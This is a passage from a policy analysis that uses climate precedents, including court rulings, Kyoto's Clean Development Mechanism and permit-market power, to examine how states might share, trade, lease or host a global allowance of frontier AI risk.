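Equal shares have had more influence on judges than on negotiators. In March 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the country's climate law was partly unconstitutional. The judges used a calculation by the German Advisory Council on the Environment, a different body from the one that proposed the 2009 budget. The council started with a global budget that gave a 67 per cent chance of keeping warming to 1.75°C. Germany's share, in proportion to its population, was 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards. Under the law, Germany would have used nearly all of that by 2030.

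The judges faulted the law because it lacked adequate rules for cutting emissions after 2030. By allowing high emissions until then, parliament risked forcing young people to accept drastic restrictions on their freedom later. The per-capita budget of 6.7 billion tonnes was important evidence of how little Germany could emit after 2030, but the judges did not require the country to keep to it. They considered the figure uncertain and accepted that the constitution does not prescribe one way of dividing the world's budget. They also found no breach of the state's duty to protect the climate. Parliament soon tightened its 2030 target and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

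The court rejected the claims of people in Bangladesh and Nepal who had joined the German case. It had used an equal share of the world's budget to protect Germans from their own government's delays, but it gave people in poorer countries no right to the emissions that Germany would leave unused.

The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar calculation in *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), a case brought by an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women. It ruled by 16 votes to 1 that Switzerland had violated their right to respect for private and family life by failing to protect them adequately from climate change. One failing was that Switzerland had not quantified its national emission limits, through a carbon budget or otherwise. The Swiss government had argued that no established method existed for calculating a national carbon budget.

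The court cited an estimate that an equal per-capita share would leave Switzerland 0.44 billion tonnes, enough to last until about 2033 under its planned cuts. The judges observed that Swiss policy allowed more emissions than even an equal share would. They required some way of quantifying the limits, but they did not legally require equal shares, and they left the choice of measures to the Swiss authorities. In both cases, judges treated population as a reasonable way to measure one country's effort, but neither court had the power to give every country a matching share.

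### Fair-share studies

Recent research suggests that equal shares would be even harder to apply if they covered the past. Hale, Halling and colleagues (2026), in *Climate Fairness and Growth*, calculate each country's fair share of the carbon dioxide that people can still emit before 2050 with an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. They use this formula:

fair share = population share × 500 billion tonnes + (equal share of past emissions − actual past emissions)

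The calculation counts emissions from 1850 onwards and discounts older ones by 2 per cent a year. Suppose a country has 5 per cent of the world's people and has emitted 60 billion tonnes more than its equal share of past emissions. Its equal share of the remaining budget is 25 billion tonnes, so deducting the 60 billion leaves it with a fair share of minus 35 billion. Most advanced economies have strongly negative shares, including the United States, Canada and much of western Europe.

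Trading spare allowance could not cover the shortfall. Hale and colleagues simulate a future in which developing countries reach the average income of today's advanced economies by 2050. Some countries would have about 180 billion tonnes of allowance left over, but the rich countries' debts and the excess needs of countries that outgrow their shares would total about 1,073 billion tonnes. The spare allowance would cover 17 per cent of that total. If every country immediately had the cleaner pattern of growth seen in advanced economies, coverage would rise to 38 per cent. India could reach the target income within its share only in this second case.

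The simulation is a severe test because a country with one-twentieth of the target income would have to grow by about 11 per cent a year for 28 years, far faster than nearly any country has managed. The result also depends on the temperature limit. With a budget for 2°C, coverage is 82 per cent without the cleaner pattern of growth and more than 100 per cent with it. If governments adopt a fair formula after most of the budget has gone, it can therefore produce claims that nobody can satisfy.

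### How AI negotiations would compare

The transfers could be at least as large for AI. In 1997 the United States would have needed to buy permits for about 18 per cent of the world's carbon emissions. In the earlier three-country example, it would need to buy 71 of the world's 100 units of AI risk. This would cost around $280 billion a year at the earlier assumed price of $4 trillion a decade for the whole allowance. China might also repeat its history with carbon, gaining from equal shares at first but becoming a buyer if its AI industry grew much faster than everyone else's.

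An agreement between the United States and China alone could cover most frontier AI development, whereas climate negotiators needed dozens of countries. This should make a limit easier to agree on but equal shares harder to obtain. In 1997, American senators wanted commitments from China, India and other developing countries because they expected those countries' emissions to overtake the rich world's within two decades. A poor country with no frontier AI developers has much less to offer, unless developers might move there to escape the limits.

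Rules for bringing a treaty into force could make the imbalance worse. Kyoto could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including rich countries responsible for 55 per cent of the rich world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. When some delegates suggested raising the emissions threshold to 75 per cent, Estrada proposed a footnote stating that this would give one country a veto. An AI treaty with a similar rule based on compute would give the United States a veto at any threshold above 28 per cent.

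Military competition would make refusal even more likely. An equal per-capita rule would have let China emit about four times as much carbon as the United States, but American generals had little reason to fear the emissions themselves. They would have much more reason to fear China being allowed to develop four times as much frontier AI, even if the permits were free. A treaty that limited both countries could still make each safer, but the American government would compare its share with China's as well as with its own needs.

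AI negotiators also lack an agreed total, as climate negotiators did in 1992, and an equal per-capita rule would give countries with large AI industries a reason to argue for a high one. Under grandfathering, the United States could keep all of its current development with a total equal to today's risk. Under an equal per-capita rule, it would receive 4 per cent of the total but accounts for 72 per cent of today's risk, so it would need a total 18 times as large to keep that development without buying allowances from other countries.

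## Who gained when rich states bought carbon credits from poor ones

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol gave developing countries no emission allowances, but under its Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), projects that cut emissions in those countries could earn credits. Rich countries could buy these credits and count them towards their own targets. Each credit, called a certified emission reduction (CER), represents one tonne of carbon dioxide or an equivalent amount of another gas. The scheme had issued 2.29 billion credits by the end of 2022, according to the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC) chart *Distribution of CERs issued by Host Party* (2022). Its results are the best available evidence of what might happen if poor states sold shares of an AI risk allowance to rich ones.

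### How a project earned credits

In an example from Scientific American's *Making Carbon Markets Work (extended version)*, a British company pays for a wind farm in China that replaces coal power. The developer of such a project first wrote a document that described it and estimated the baseline, the emissions that would have occurred without the project. The host government had to approve the project, and an accredited auditor checked the document's claims. A UN body, the Executive Board, then decided whether to register the project. Once the turbines were running, an auditor verified their output, and the board issued credits equal to the baseline minus actual emissions. The developer could then sell the credits.

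The number of credits depended heavily on the baseline. *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential* (Wara 2008) gives typical emissions of 0.92 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour for coal power and 0.35 for modern gas power. A wind farm that generates 100,000 megawatt-hours a year would save 92,000 tonnes if it replaced coal and 35,000 if it replaced gas. If someone would have built the wind farm anyway, it should earn no credits.

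Developers had to show that their projects were "additional", meaning that they would not have gone ahead without the credits. *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual test for renewable energy. A project passed if the developer's calculations showed its rate of return exceeding a benchmark only when income from credits was included. With a benchmark of 8 per cent, a wind farm that expected to earn 7 per cent without credits and 9 per cent with them would pass. A developer who privately expected 8.5 per cent without credits had a strong reason to report 7, and regulators could rarely check.

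A company that bought a credit could emit an extra tonne at home. If the project abroad that earned the credit would have happened anyway, nothing offset that tonne, so the purchase wasted money and global emissions rose.

A national share of the AI risk allowance would need no baseline: India, for example, would own its share from the first day and could sell it without showing what Indian developers would otherwise have built.

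### Which countries earned them

The table's credit figures are for April 2022 and come from UNFCCC's *Distribution of expected CERs from registered projects by Host Party* (2022). They count the credits that registered projects expected to earn each year, about 1.01 billion in total. The population figures are rounded and are for 2026.

| | Share of expected credits | Share of world population | Credits a year per 1,000 people |
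|---|---|---|---|
| China | 58.8% | 17% | 420 |
| India | 11.7% | 18% | 80 |
| Brazil | 4.9% | 3% | 230 |
| South Africa | 1.0% | 1% | 160 |
| Bangladesh | 0.9% | 2% | 50 |

China expected five times as many credits as India, although India has slightly more people. The chart groups most African countries with other small sellers, which together had 10.1 per cent of all credits. Even if all of that group's credits had gone to Africa, the continent would have had about 11 per cent of the total, or 75 credits per 1,000 people. By the same reasoning, the least developed countries (the UN's category for the poorest states) had at most 11 per cent.

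A separate track let developers register many small projects, such as household stoves, as a single programme. Nepal, Malawi, Bangladesh, Uganda and Kenya all ranked high on it. But UNFCCC's *Distribution of CERs issued by Host Party* (2023) reports only 70 million credits issued under the whole track by the end of 2023, about 3 per cent of the main scheme's total at the end of 2022.

Part of the reason is that a country had to have emissions, or be about to have them, before anyone could pay to reduce them. China was quickly building coal power stations and chemical plants, while a village without electricity had little to cut. The Executive Board tried to correct for this by letting some projects calculate their baseline from the energy poor people would have used if they could have afforded it. This helped poor countries, but it also produced credits for emissions that nobody had been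 releasing.

Large projects also had an advantage because much of the cost of paperwork was the same whatever a project's size. Wara found that the 45 largest registered projects, 5 per cent of the total, accounted for 64 per cent of the credits expected by the end of 2012.

### A waste gas worth more than the product

The most profitable projects were at factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 and produce HFC-23 as a waste gas. Under CDM rules, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Major producers in rich countries had chosen to capture and destroy the gas, while factories in developing countries released it. Nineteen projects, mostly in China and India, signed up to destroy it for credits. They received about a third of all credits issued up to October 2013, according to the French climate economics institute I4CE (2014).

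Wara calculated what a factory could earn for each kilogram of refrigerant it made:

| Per kilogram of refrigerant | Amount |
|---|---|
| HFC-23 produced | 0.03 kg |
| Equivalent in carbon dioxide | 351 kg |
| Income from credits, at €10 each | €3.51 |
| Cost of destroying the HFC-23 | €0.09 |
| Credit income left over | €3.42 |
| Wholesale price of the refrigerant | €1.60 |

The credits brought in nearly forty times what it cost to destroy the HFC-23, and more than twice the price of the refrigerant. A factory could have made money by producing refrigerant nobody wanted, just to destroy the waste HFC-23. Together, the nineteen projects were expected to earn 81.8 million credits a year, worth €818 million at €10 each. Wara cites an estimate that destroying all the HFC-23 from developing countries would have cost about $31 million a year.

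The Executive Board saw the danger and admitted only factories with at least three years of operating history between 2000 and 2004. It also gave no credit for waste gas above 3 per cent of refrigerant output. The American chemical company DuPont had cut its own figure to 1.3 per cent and wanted the board to set the limit there. The nineteen factories reported an average of 2.99 per cent. Wara also found that output at participating factories grew by 50 per cent while they were establishing their baselines, compared with a forecast of 33 per cent for the industry. The factories may have been inflating their baselines, though Wara acknowledges that ordinary demand could also explain the growth.

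Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) provide later and stronger evidence in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*. They report that two factories produced less waste gas when they could not claim credits for it. Based on these factories and similar Russian projects under another Kyoto scheme, they estimate that 68 per cent of HFC-23 credits represented real reductions, well above their figure for any other type of project they assessed. Buyers paid far too much for the destruction of HFC-23, but they got more real reductions per credit than they did from wind farms.

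### Who kept the money

China's government took a large part of the HFC-23 income through a 65 per cent levy. On Wara's figures, the government would receive €2.28 of the €3.51 in credit income per kilogram, leaving the factory €1.14 after the cost of destroying the gas. The levy was meant to pay for sustainable development, but by 2008 the fund that held the money had more than $2 billion and had not yet paid anything out.

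The levy captured money that would otherwise have been a windfall for factory owners, but it also gave the government a reason not to ban HFC-23 emissions. Factories could no longer have earned credits for destroying the gas once the law required it. Cames, Harthan and colleagues (2016), in *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?*, consider this an unsolvable dilemma for international credits. Refusing credits for cuts that the law requires gives governments a reason not to pass the law, while granting them makes buyers pay for cuts that would have happened anyway.

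Early buyers also stood to gain. Many developers sold their credits before the UN had issued them, at a discount because the project might fail or the board might reject it. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2010), a campaign group, reported that the World Bank had been involved in buying almost 129 million HFC-23 credits for €775 million, or about €6 each. At the 2010 market price they were worth €1.76 billion. The difference, nearly €1 billion, was more than the sellers received. Some of it was fair payment for taking on risk, since the buyers would have lost money if prices had fallen below what they paid before they could use or resell the credits.

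Companies in rich countries saved money too. Wara reports that issued credits sold for about 80 per cent of the price of a European emission allowance, so a company could cover a tonne of emissions for €16 instead of €20. I4CE concludes that the CDM achieved its main aim of cutting the cost of meeting Kyoto targets. Consultants earned fees for preparing the documents, and Wara thinks some projects had few other costs.

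The number of credits is a poor measure of whether people near a project became better off. Destroying HFC-23 requires equipment at a factory and changes little for the neighbours. Efficient stoves should help more directly, but Probst and colleagues describe a randomised trial in India that found no significant fall in firewood use. Researchers gave new stoves to 96 of 187 households under a CDM-approved project. About 40 per cent of the households with new stoves kept using their old ones, and some may have cooked larger meals, which would benefit a poor family but save no carbon. Cames and colleagues accept that some projects brought significant local benefits, as well as new technology and expertise.

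### Would the projects have happened anyway?

Wara doubted many of the claims from China's power sector. The government planned 23 gas-fired power stations between 2005 and 2009, partly for cleaner air and energy security, and had backed a pipeline to supply them. Developers still applied for credits, arguing that gas was too expensive without them. Because the state controlled both the companies and electricity prices, UN officials could hardly tell what it would have built without the credits.

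Calel and colleagues tested such claims without estimating anyone's profits, by comparing Indian wind farms built in the same state and year. If a developer built a small wind farm without credits, a larger one in a windier place and closer to the grid should also have been worth building without them. For example, the 91.8-megawatt farm at Jangi in Gujarat received credits. Ten miles away at Surajbari, another developer built a 7.5-megawatt farm in the same year without them, although that farm was expected to generate about 5 per cent less power per megawatt and was 3 miles further from a substation.

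Of 476 wind farms with CDM support, 257 were better on all three measures than at least one farm without it. Those 257 accounted for 52 per cent of the credits approved for Indian wind power. This is a minimum, because the method misses any farm that didn't need the money but had no suitable match. The method could still misclassify some farms, for example if a small farm's owner had unusually cheap land. But the result held in many checks, including comparisons within the same village and between similar developers.

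A lottery would have given fewer credits to these 257 farms. Calel and colleagues suggest that Indian officials favoured the projects that would contribute most to development. These were often the larger farms in better places, which least needed help. If buyers used all the credits from the 257 farms, global emissions rose by 28 million tonnes. To make up for this, the other supported farms would have had to cut 2.12 tonnes for every credit they received.

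Cames and colleagues covered far more of the scheme, but with less direct evidence. They examined the CDM's rules and how developers had applied them, then judged how likely each type of project was to deliver real cuts without overstating them. They put 85 per cent of the 5,655 projects, and 73 per cent of the credits that could be issued from 2013 to 2020, in the lowest category of likelihood. Most of the projects in this category were wind and hydropower. Credits added so little to these projects' income that they would seldom have been the reason anyone built them. The percentages are based on judgements about types of project, so the actual share of false credits could be higher or lower than 73 per cent.

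Probst and colleagues combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects, which had received 972 million credits, and estimated that only about 16 per cent of those credits represented real reductions. The estimate includes forest projects in voluntary markets and in California, so it does not measure the CDM alone. For Chinese wind farms, they relied on a study that found no significant evidence that CDM-supported farms were less profitable than others, and they counted the real reductions as zero. Zero may be too low, because the study could have missed a small effect. But the Indian results also suggest that much of the money for wind power went to farms that developers would have built without it.

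### The market collapses

Credit prices stayed high until 2012, the last year of Kyoto's first round of targets, but by 2013 a credit cost less than €1. Europe's recession had reduced its companies' emissions and their need for credits. In 2013 the European Union, the largest buyer, also stopped accepting HFC-23 credits, and it accepted credits from newly registered projects only if the projects were in the least developed countries. This rule finally gave the poorest countries an advantage, but by then few buyers wanted credits.

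Many project owners stopped claiming credits. Calel and colleagues estimated that the CDM would generate 10.65 billion credits by 2030, more than four times what the UN had issued by the end of 2022. NewClimate Institute's *Impacts of the Clean Development Mechanism* (2015), which draws on a survey of 1,310 projects, describes owners who kept their equipment running, and so kept cutting emissions, without claiming credits. A wind farm can still sell electricity when credits are worthless, but a landfill that burns off methane may have no other income, which leaves its owner little reason to keep paying for the work.

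### Selling a share without a project

Giving each country its own share of the allowance would solve the worst problem with the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), which was that sellers could earn credits by exaggerating how much they would otherwise have emitted. If India had no share and instead earned AI credits by creating less risk than expected, its government could announce a huge frontier AI project, persuade auditors that it was serious, and collect payment for cancelling it. Under the equal per-person rule, India would gain nothing by doing this, because its share would depend only on its population.

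Russia's position under Kyoto is a closer precedent than the CDM. Wara notes that negotiators gave Russia generous emission allowances to induce it to join, and that its economy had shrunk after the Soviet collapse. Russia therefore had spare allowances without having done anything to reduce emissions. Selling them would have kept the rich countries within their combined cap, but buyers could have emitted more than if Russia had left the allowances unused. Likewise, if India sold allowances for 18 units of AI risk that its own developers did not need, people would face up to 18 more units of risk than if India had left those allowances unused.

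Population-based shares would also prevent China from receiving five times as much as India because China had more factories and projects. Some states would still be better at selling than others, since a seller would need lawyers, economists who understood the AI industry and officials able to resist a bad offer. Small states would probably rely on brokers. If a decade's allowance of 100 units cost $4 trillion, as assumed earlier, India's 18 units would be worth $720 billion. If India sold them early at the same discount as the HFC-23 credits that the World Bank helped to buy, it would receive only about $317 billion.

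Demand for AI risk shares could be even more fragile than demand for carbon credits was. The EU alone could make most CDM credits nearly worthless by changing its rules, and the United States would be the main buyer of AI risk shares. If the United States left the treaty, or its developers found a much safer way to work, poor states could lose most of their expected income, and a government that had borrowed against future sales would be in serious trouble.

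The purpose of the payment is also unclear. The CDM was supposed to pay people to reduce emissions, and critics condemned the €3.42 left over from each kilogram of refrigerant because it far exceeded the cost of the work. A state without frontier developers would do no work to sell its share, so nearly the whole price would be surplus. That is reasonable if the payment is compensation for exposing its people to danger, or rent for something they own. It cannot be justified as a reward for making AI safer, because the sale lets someone else create more risk.

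A treaty could require sellers to spend the money on inspectors, safety research or protection against engineered diseases. As under the CDM, officials would have to judge whether a government might be claiming credit for work it had already planned. A mistake would do less harm, though, because it would waste money without increasing the permitted risk. Wara suggested replacing the CDM with a fund like the one that helped developing countries phase out ozone-damaging chemicals by paying for the work. A similar fund for AI would buy more safety per dollar than purchases of unused shares, but poor states would receive only the cost of approved work and would have nothing of their own to sell.

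## What happens to the price when only a few states are buying

States could sell or lease units of the risk allowance. In a sale, the buyer permanently keeps the seller's entitlement, including the units it brings in every later period. In a lease, the entitlement returns to its owner after an agreed time, such as a decade. Either way, a registry would move the units between national accounts.

The price depends on the number of buyers as well as on what the units are worth to them. In this example, surplus states offer ten-year leases on 60 units they cannot use. Demand is P = 100 − Q, where Q is the number of units leased and P is the price per unit in billions of dollars. The first unit is worth about $100 billion to the buyer who values it most, and the sixtieth is worth $40 billion.

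If many buyers compete, the price settles at $40 billion per unit. At a lower price, they would want more than 60 units and would outbid each other, and at a higher price, some units would go unsold. Sellers earn 60 × $40 billion, or $2.4 trillion. The price per unit is the same as in the earlier examples, which valued 100 units at $4 trillion.

Nearly all the demand might come from the United States and China. If they agree not to outbid each other, they could offer $1 billion a unit, and a state with no developers would have reason to accept because it has no better use for its units. A state that held out for $2 billion would probably fail. Its unit is worth at least $40 billion to the buyers, but if they had to pay every seller $2 billion a unit, the other 59 units would cost them an extra $59 billion. At $1 billion a unit, sellers would earn $60 billion in total, a fortieth of what they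 would earn in a competitive market.

Sellers could also act together. They would earn the most by leasing 50 units at $50 billion each and leaving 10 unused. They would earn only 4 per cent more this way than by competing, so they would act together mainly to protect themselves against the buyers. If both sides negotiated as blocs, the price would depend on their bargaining. The 60 units are worth a total of $4,200 billion to the buyers, and the last row of the table assumes that the two sides split this value evenly.

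| Who acts together | Units used | Price per unit ($ billion) | Sellers' revenue ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 40 | 2,400 |
| Buyers | 60 | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| Sellers | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Both sides | 60 | 35 | 2,100 |

### Why equal shares strengthen the largest buyer

Buyer power is a large buyer's ability to lower the price by limiting what it buys or what it will pay. *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (Hahn, 1984) models one large company that trades pollution permits with many small companies. The large company knows that buying more permits raises the price of all the permits it buys. If it can buy 50 permits at $50 each but must pay $51 each to get 51, the extra permit costs 51 × 51 − 50 × 50, or $101. It therefore stops buying while another permit is still worth more to it than the market price, and spends more on cutting its own pollution.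 The small companies sell fewer permits at a lower price, and the total cost of meeting the limit rises.

*Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (Montero, 2009), a survey of the research, explains that the large company lacks this power only if it starts with exactly as many permits as it would use at the competitive price. The company then has no reason to trade. Grandfathering would bring the United States close to this point. Under an equal per-capita rule, the United States would receive 4 units in the earlier three-country example, while its developers use 75. The per-capita rule therefore gives poor states the most to sell, but also gives the largest buyer the strongest reason to hold the price down.

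Governments could add buyers by letting companies buy units directly. In *The Economic and Environmental Implications of the US Repudiation*, Löschel and Zhang (2002) expect little market power in a carbon market where companies trade, and note that the EU's planned scheme would cover 4,000 to 5,000 large polluters. But frontier AI has only a handful of developers. Governments can also influence the price without buying anything. Montero points out that a country can lower its companies' demand for permits by subsidising cleaner technology, or restrict supply by taxing permit exports. Washington could similarly subsidise safer algorithms, which would make units cheaper and also reduce the danger.

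### Permit markets with few traders

When the United States left Kyoto, the countries with spare permits, mainly Russia and Ukraine but also Eastern Europe, lost their biggest customer. In Löschel and Zhang's model of the 2010 market, the sellers had 352 million tonnes to spare (measured in carbon, not carbon dioxide), but the remaining buyers needed only 298 million, so competition would drive the price to zero. The table compares this result with three cases in which the sellers hold permits back.

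| | Price per tonne | Tonnes sold (millions) | Sellers' profit ($ billion) | Cut in emissions (millions of tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the US, competition | $41 | 482 | 17.5 | 460 |
| Without the US, competition | $0 | 298 | 0 | 0 |
| Without the US, only the former Soviet states hold back | $36 | 188 | 6.2 | 140 |
| Without the US, both groups hold back separately | $46 | 166 | 7.5 | 146 |
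| Without the US, sellers' cartel | $66 | 126 | 8.3 | 172 |

Even a cartel would recover less than half of the profit the sellers lost when the United States left. It would earn only about a tenth more than the two groups of sellers could earn separately, and each member would be tempted to sell more than it had agreed to. These figures are a model's predictions, and they assume that buyers compete. That was reasonable for a market that included Japan, Canada and most of Europe, but it would be a much less safe assumption for AI.

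A seller may also avoid pushing up the permit price to protect its other business. Russia, for example, exports oil and gas, and *Market power in the market for greenhouse gas emission permits* (2002) points out that expensive permits could lower the price Russia gets for these fuels. A surplus state that supplies chips or electricity to AI companies would have a similar reason for restraint.

Böhringer and Löschel (2001), in *Market Power in International Emissions Trading*, found that holding back permits would make no difference to emissions if the United States stayed in, but would prevent a return to business as usual if it left. Unlike a country with factories, which can use the permits it doesn't sell, a country without frontier developers cannot use its spare units of AI risk. Withholding 10 units, as the sellers' cartel does in the example, would therefore make everyone safer.

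Evidence from actual trading is thinner. Löschel and Zhang cite Godby's laboratory experiments from 2000 among research showing that dominant buyers or sellers may be able to move permit prices. In the American sulphur market, four companies received 43 per cent of the permits for 1995 to 1999, yet the studies Montero reviews found no sign that they manipulated the price. None of those studies directly compared prices with the companies' costs of cutting pollution, which would be the best test. A few paper mills and towns on Wisconsin's Fox River could trade water pollution rights in the early 1980s, but there is a record of only one trade, despite the large savings economists expected. A market with two main buyers could be just as inactive.

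### Protecting the sellers

A common auction would stop buyers from playing small states off against each other. The clearing house suggested earlier for pooling small shares could run it and charge every winner the same price. But Montero warns that such auctions can produce prices far below the competitive level, even when bidders have no secret agreement.

Suppose two identical buyers in the example bid for the 60 units, and the highest losing bid sets the price. Each bids $100 billion a unit for 30 units and nothing for a thirty-first. Together they win all 60 units, the highest losing bid is zero, and both pay nothing. Neither can gain by bidding for more. To win a thirty-first unit, a buyer would have to beat one of the other's $100 billion bids, and would then pay $100 billion for every unit it won.

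Montero's solution gives buyers rebates so that each pays, on net, the value that its purchases take away from the others. This makes honest bidding the best strategy, but it does little to protect the sellers' revenue. If one of the two buyers stayed away, the other would use 50 units instead of 30, and the extra 20 would be worth $400 billion to it. Each buyer would therefore pay $400 billion after the rebate. Sellers would receive $800 billion, a third of the competitive amount. If the two buyers bid as one, they could get all 60 units and pay nothing.

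A price floor would help the sellers more. With a minimum of $40 billion per unit, even buyers acting together would lease all 60 units, because the last one is worth that much to them. But the right minimum is hard to set. If safer methods reduced demand to P = 70 − Q, buyers would lease only 30 units at the floor price. Sellers would still earn $1,200 billion, twice what they would get from competition without a floor, but they would have to decide whose units went unsold. A selling government could also secretly undercut the floor by charging the full price and giving the buyer's companies tax breaks.

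A sellers' cartel would face the same temptation and would have no treaty to enforce its price. It would have to persuade well over a hundred governments to leave a sixth of their units idle, even though each could earn up to $50 billion for every idle unit it leased on the side. A smaller cartel would be easier to organise but would have less power. India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria would hold about 28 of the 60 units. If all other states leased out everything they had, and buyers competed, the four would earn $1,120 billion by leasing all 28 units at $40 billion each, but only $1,107 billion by leasing 27 at $41 billion, so they would lose money by holding back. They could still be useful as a negotiating bloc if the buyers joined forces.

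Leasing limits the damage from a bad price because the state gets its entitlement back when the lease ends. A lease at $40 billion per decade brings in roughly $4 billion a year. At 5 per cent interest, the right to receive that income forever is worth $80 billion, but a government that must pay 15 per cent to borrow would value it at only $27 billion. A rich buyer could offer that government $30 billion for permanent ownership, and it might gladly accept, although its successors would lose an asset worth far more. However, a state that leases its entitlement still bears the loss if demand later collapses.

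Leases do not remove buyer power, however. In a numerical example by Montero, a large buyer that can trade only once buys 1.44 units of a stock of permits, compared with 2.5 under competition, to keep the price down. If it can trade repeatedly, it lowers the opening price by only about 4 per cent, because sellers hold on to their permits in the expectation that it will return. A large seller in the same market can raise the opening price by 55 per cent. But sellers can hold on to permits only while they remain valid. If unused units of AI risk expired at the end of each decade, a state that refused a low offer would lose that decade's income.

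Montero shows that a large buyer may do better by staying out of an auction and buying cheaply from small winners afterwards. A resale ban would prevent this, and would also stop traders from buying units from poor governments to resell at a large profit. But it could leave units with a developer that no longer needs them. A lease could instead require the holder to return unneeded units to their owner, who could then lease them to someone else.

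### Buyers who are rivals and can ignore the limit

The United States and China would have good reasons not to cooperate as buyers, since each might want a unit partly to keep it from the other. If using a unit is worth $40 billion to a state, and keeping it from a rival is worth another $20 billion, the state would pay up to $60 billion. Economists have described similar behaviour among companies, which may buy extra permits to raise their competitors' costs, though Montero doubts that this has a predictable effect on trade.

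Rivalry between buyers could earn sellers extra money, and the world would be safer for as long as buyers left the units they bought unused. But one country could build up a large reserve and later use it all at once. Limiting each state's holdings or keeping leases short would reduce this danger, though sellers would then earn less from the rivalry.

Rivalry could also make units cheaper. The United States might press its allies not to lease to China, and China might do the same with states that depend on it. If this split the 60 units into two groups of 30, each group would have a single buyer, and both prices could fall close to zero without any agreement between the two countries.

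The two buyers are also the states best able to ignore the limit. In the models Montero surveys, regulators see all pollution and fully enforce the rules. For AI, suppose that each unit over the limit costs a frontier state the equivalent of $15 billion in sanctions and lost trust. No buyer would pay more than that for a unit, so sellers could earn at most $900 billion from their 60 units. At $15 billion per unit, the buyers would want 85 units, so they would lease all 60 and exceed the limit by 25. If a sellers' cartel asked for $50 billion per unit, they would lease none and take the penalty.

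A frontier state could also threaten to leave the treaty, as the United States left the Kyoto Protocol. The threat would be more credible if the state expected its rival to keep to the limit anyway. If leaving would also release the rival from the limit, the state could lose more in safety than it saved on leases, so sellers could charge more.

### Sellers who vote on the total

Trading can affect the size of the limit as well as the price. Helm (2003), in *International emissions trading with endogenous allowance choices*, studied countries that choose their own emission limits. If permits are tradable, countries that care less about pollution can issue extra permits to sell. Countries that care more usually issue fewer, but not always by enough to offset the increase. Total pollution can therefore rise, even though trading makes reducing it cheaper.

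Holtsmark and Sommervoll (2008), in *International emissions trading in a non-cooperative equilibrium*, think a rise is the normal result. In their model, a country gains b from each tonne that anyone cuts, and its cost of cutting one more tonne is c times the amount it already cuts. Without trade, it cuts b/c tonnes. With trade, the permit price equals the average of all countries' b, and the number of tonnes each country cuts is that price divided by its own c.

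For example, let a large country have b = 8 and c = 1, and a small one b = 2 and c = 2. Without trade, the large country cuts 8 tonnes and the small one cuts 1 tonne. With trade, the price is 5, and they cut 5 and 2.5 tonnes respectively. The large country issues 1.5 fewer permits than it would without trade, but the small one issues 3 more, so total emissions rise by 1.5 tonnes.

Carbone, Helm and Rutherford (2008) later reached more optimistic results in *The Case for International Emission Trade*. In their model, some trading agreements could achieve almost twice the emission cuts that countries would make without trade. The best agreements paired rich buyers with China or the former Soviet Union. A few large sellers have a reason to limit the permits they issue, because issuing more would lower the price. However, Godal and Holtsmark (2010), in *International emissions trading with endogenous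 taxes*, conclude that trade would mainly redistribute income without reducing emissions.

Under an equal per-capita rule, no state could issue itself extra units, but states would still have to agree on the global total. Most states would be sellers, so sellers could control a majority vote. In the example, if buyers compete, sellers earn Q × (100 − Q) billion dollars from leasing Q units, which is highest at 50 units. If the total left them only 20 units to lease, they would earn $1,600 billion, and raising the total until they had 50 would earn them another $900 billion. If they already had 60, they would gain $100 billion by lowering the total until they had 50. These figures ignore changes in the buyers' own shares. Voting on a single total would make many small sellers behave more like the few large ones in Carbone and colleagues' model.

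The danger is greatest when the limit is strict, because buyers would also want more units. Buyers and sellers would then both profit from loosening the limit, and only their fear of a catastrophe would deter them. If each unit is a 1 in 100,000 chance of human extinction, 30 extra units would mean about 2.5 million more deaths on average. The sellers would gain about $366,000 for each of those deaths, while American regulators would spend $13 million to prevent one.

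A price floor could make this worse. If buyers acted together and paid only the $40 billion minimum, sellers' revenue would keep rising up to 60 units instead of peaking at 50. The treaty could remove the incentive by fixing the total payment in advance. If buyers owed $2,000 billion for the decade however many units they received, surplus states would gain no money by voting for more risk.

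## Moving frontier AI development to populous states with unused shares

A surplus state that does not want to sell its units could invite developers to use them on its territory. At the end of the ten-year phase-in, India would hold 9 of the world's 50 units a year, and its own companies might need almost none of them. It could offer some to a foreign frontier developer that agreed to build data centres in India. The company would gain permission to operate, and India would gain tax revenue, jobs and perhaps some influence over the company's models.

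Permission could matter more to the company than anything else about the site. If the world's whole allowance is worth $4 trillion a decade, as assumed earlier, a project that needs 5 of the 50 units would pay about $40 billion a year to lease them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who consider delay the most important difference between countries, estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its lifetime, or $5.5 billion if the site were ten times as large. A company with free units could therefore wait years for an Indian power connection and still save money.

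If India accepted the offer, it would give up the rent it could earn by leasing out the same 5 units. Hosting is the better choice if the taxes, jobs and influence are worth more than that rent, or if a few dominant buyers have pushed the rent close to zero. If the rent is that low, the threat of hosting a rival might also persuade the buyers to pay more.

### Whose share a training run uses

A treaty would have to settle whether an American company's work in India counts against India's share. Suppose the company sets up a subsidiary in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which rents a data centre in India and trains a model for customers in Brazil. Managers in California design the training run, hold the finished model and decide when to release it. The project creates 5 units of risk a year. The table uses national shares from the end of the phase-in and ignores each state's other AI projects.

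| What determines the state | State that must cover the run | Its share (units a year) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the data centre | India | 9 | 4 left over |
| Registration of the company | UAE | 0.07 | 4.9 missing |
| Control of the model | United States | 2 | 3 missing |
| Location of the users | Brazil | 1.3 | 3.7 missing |

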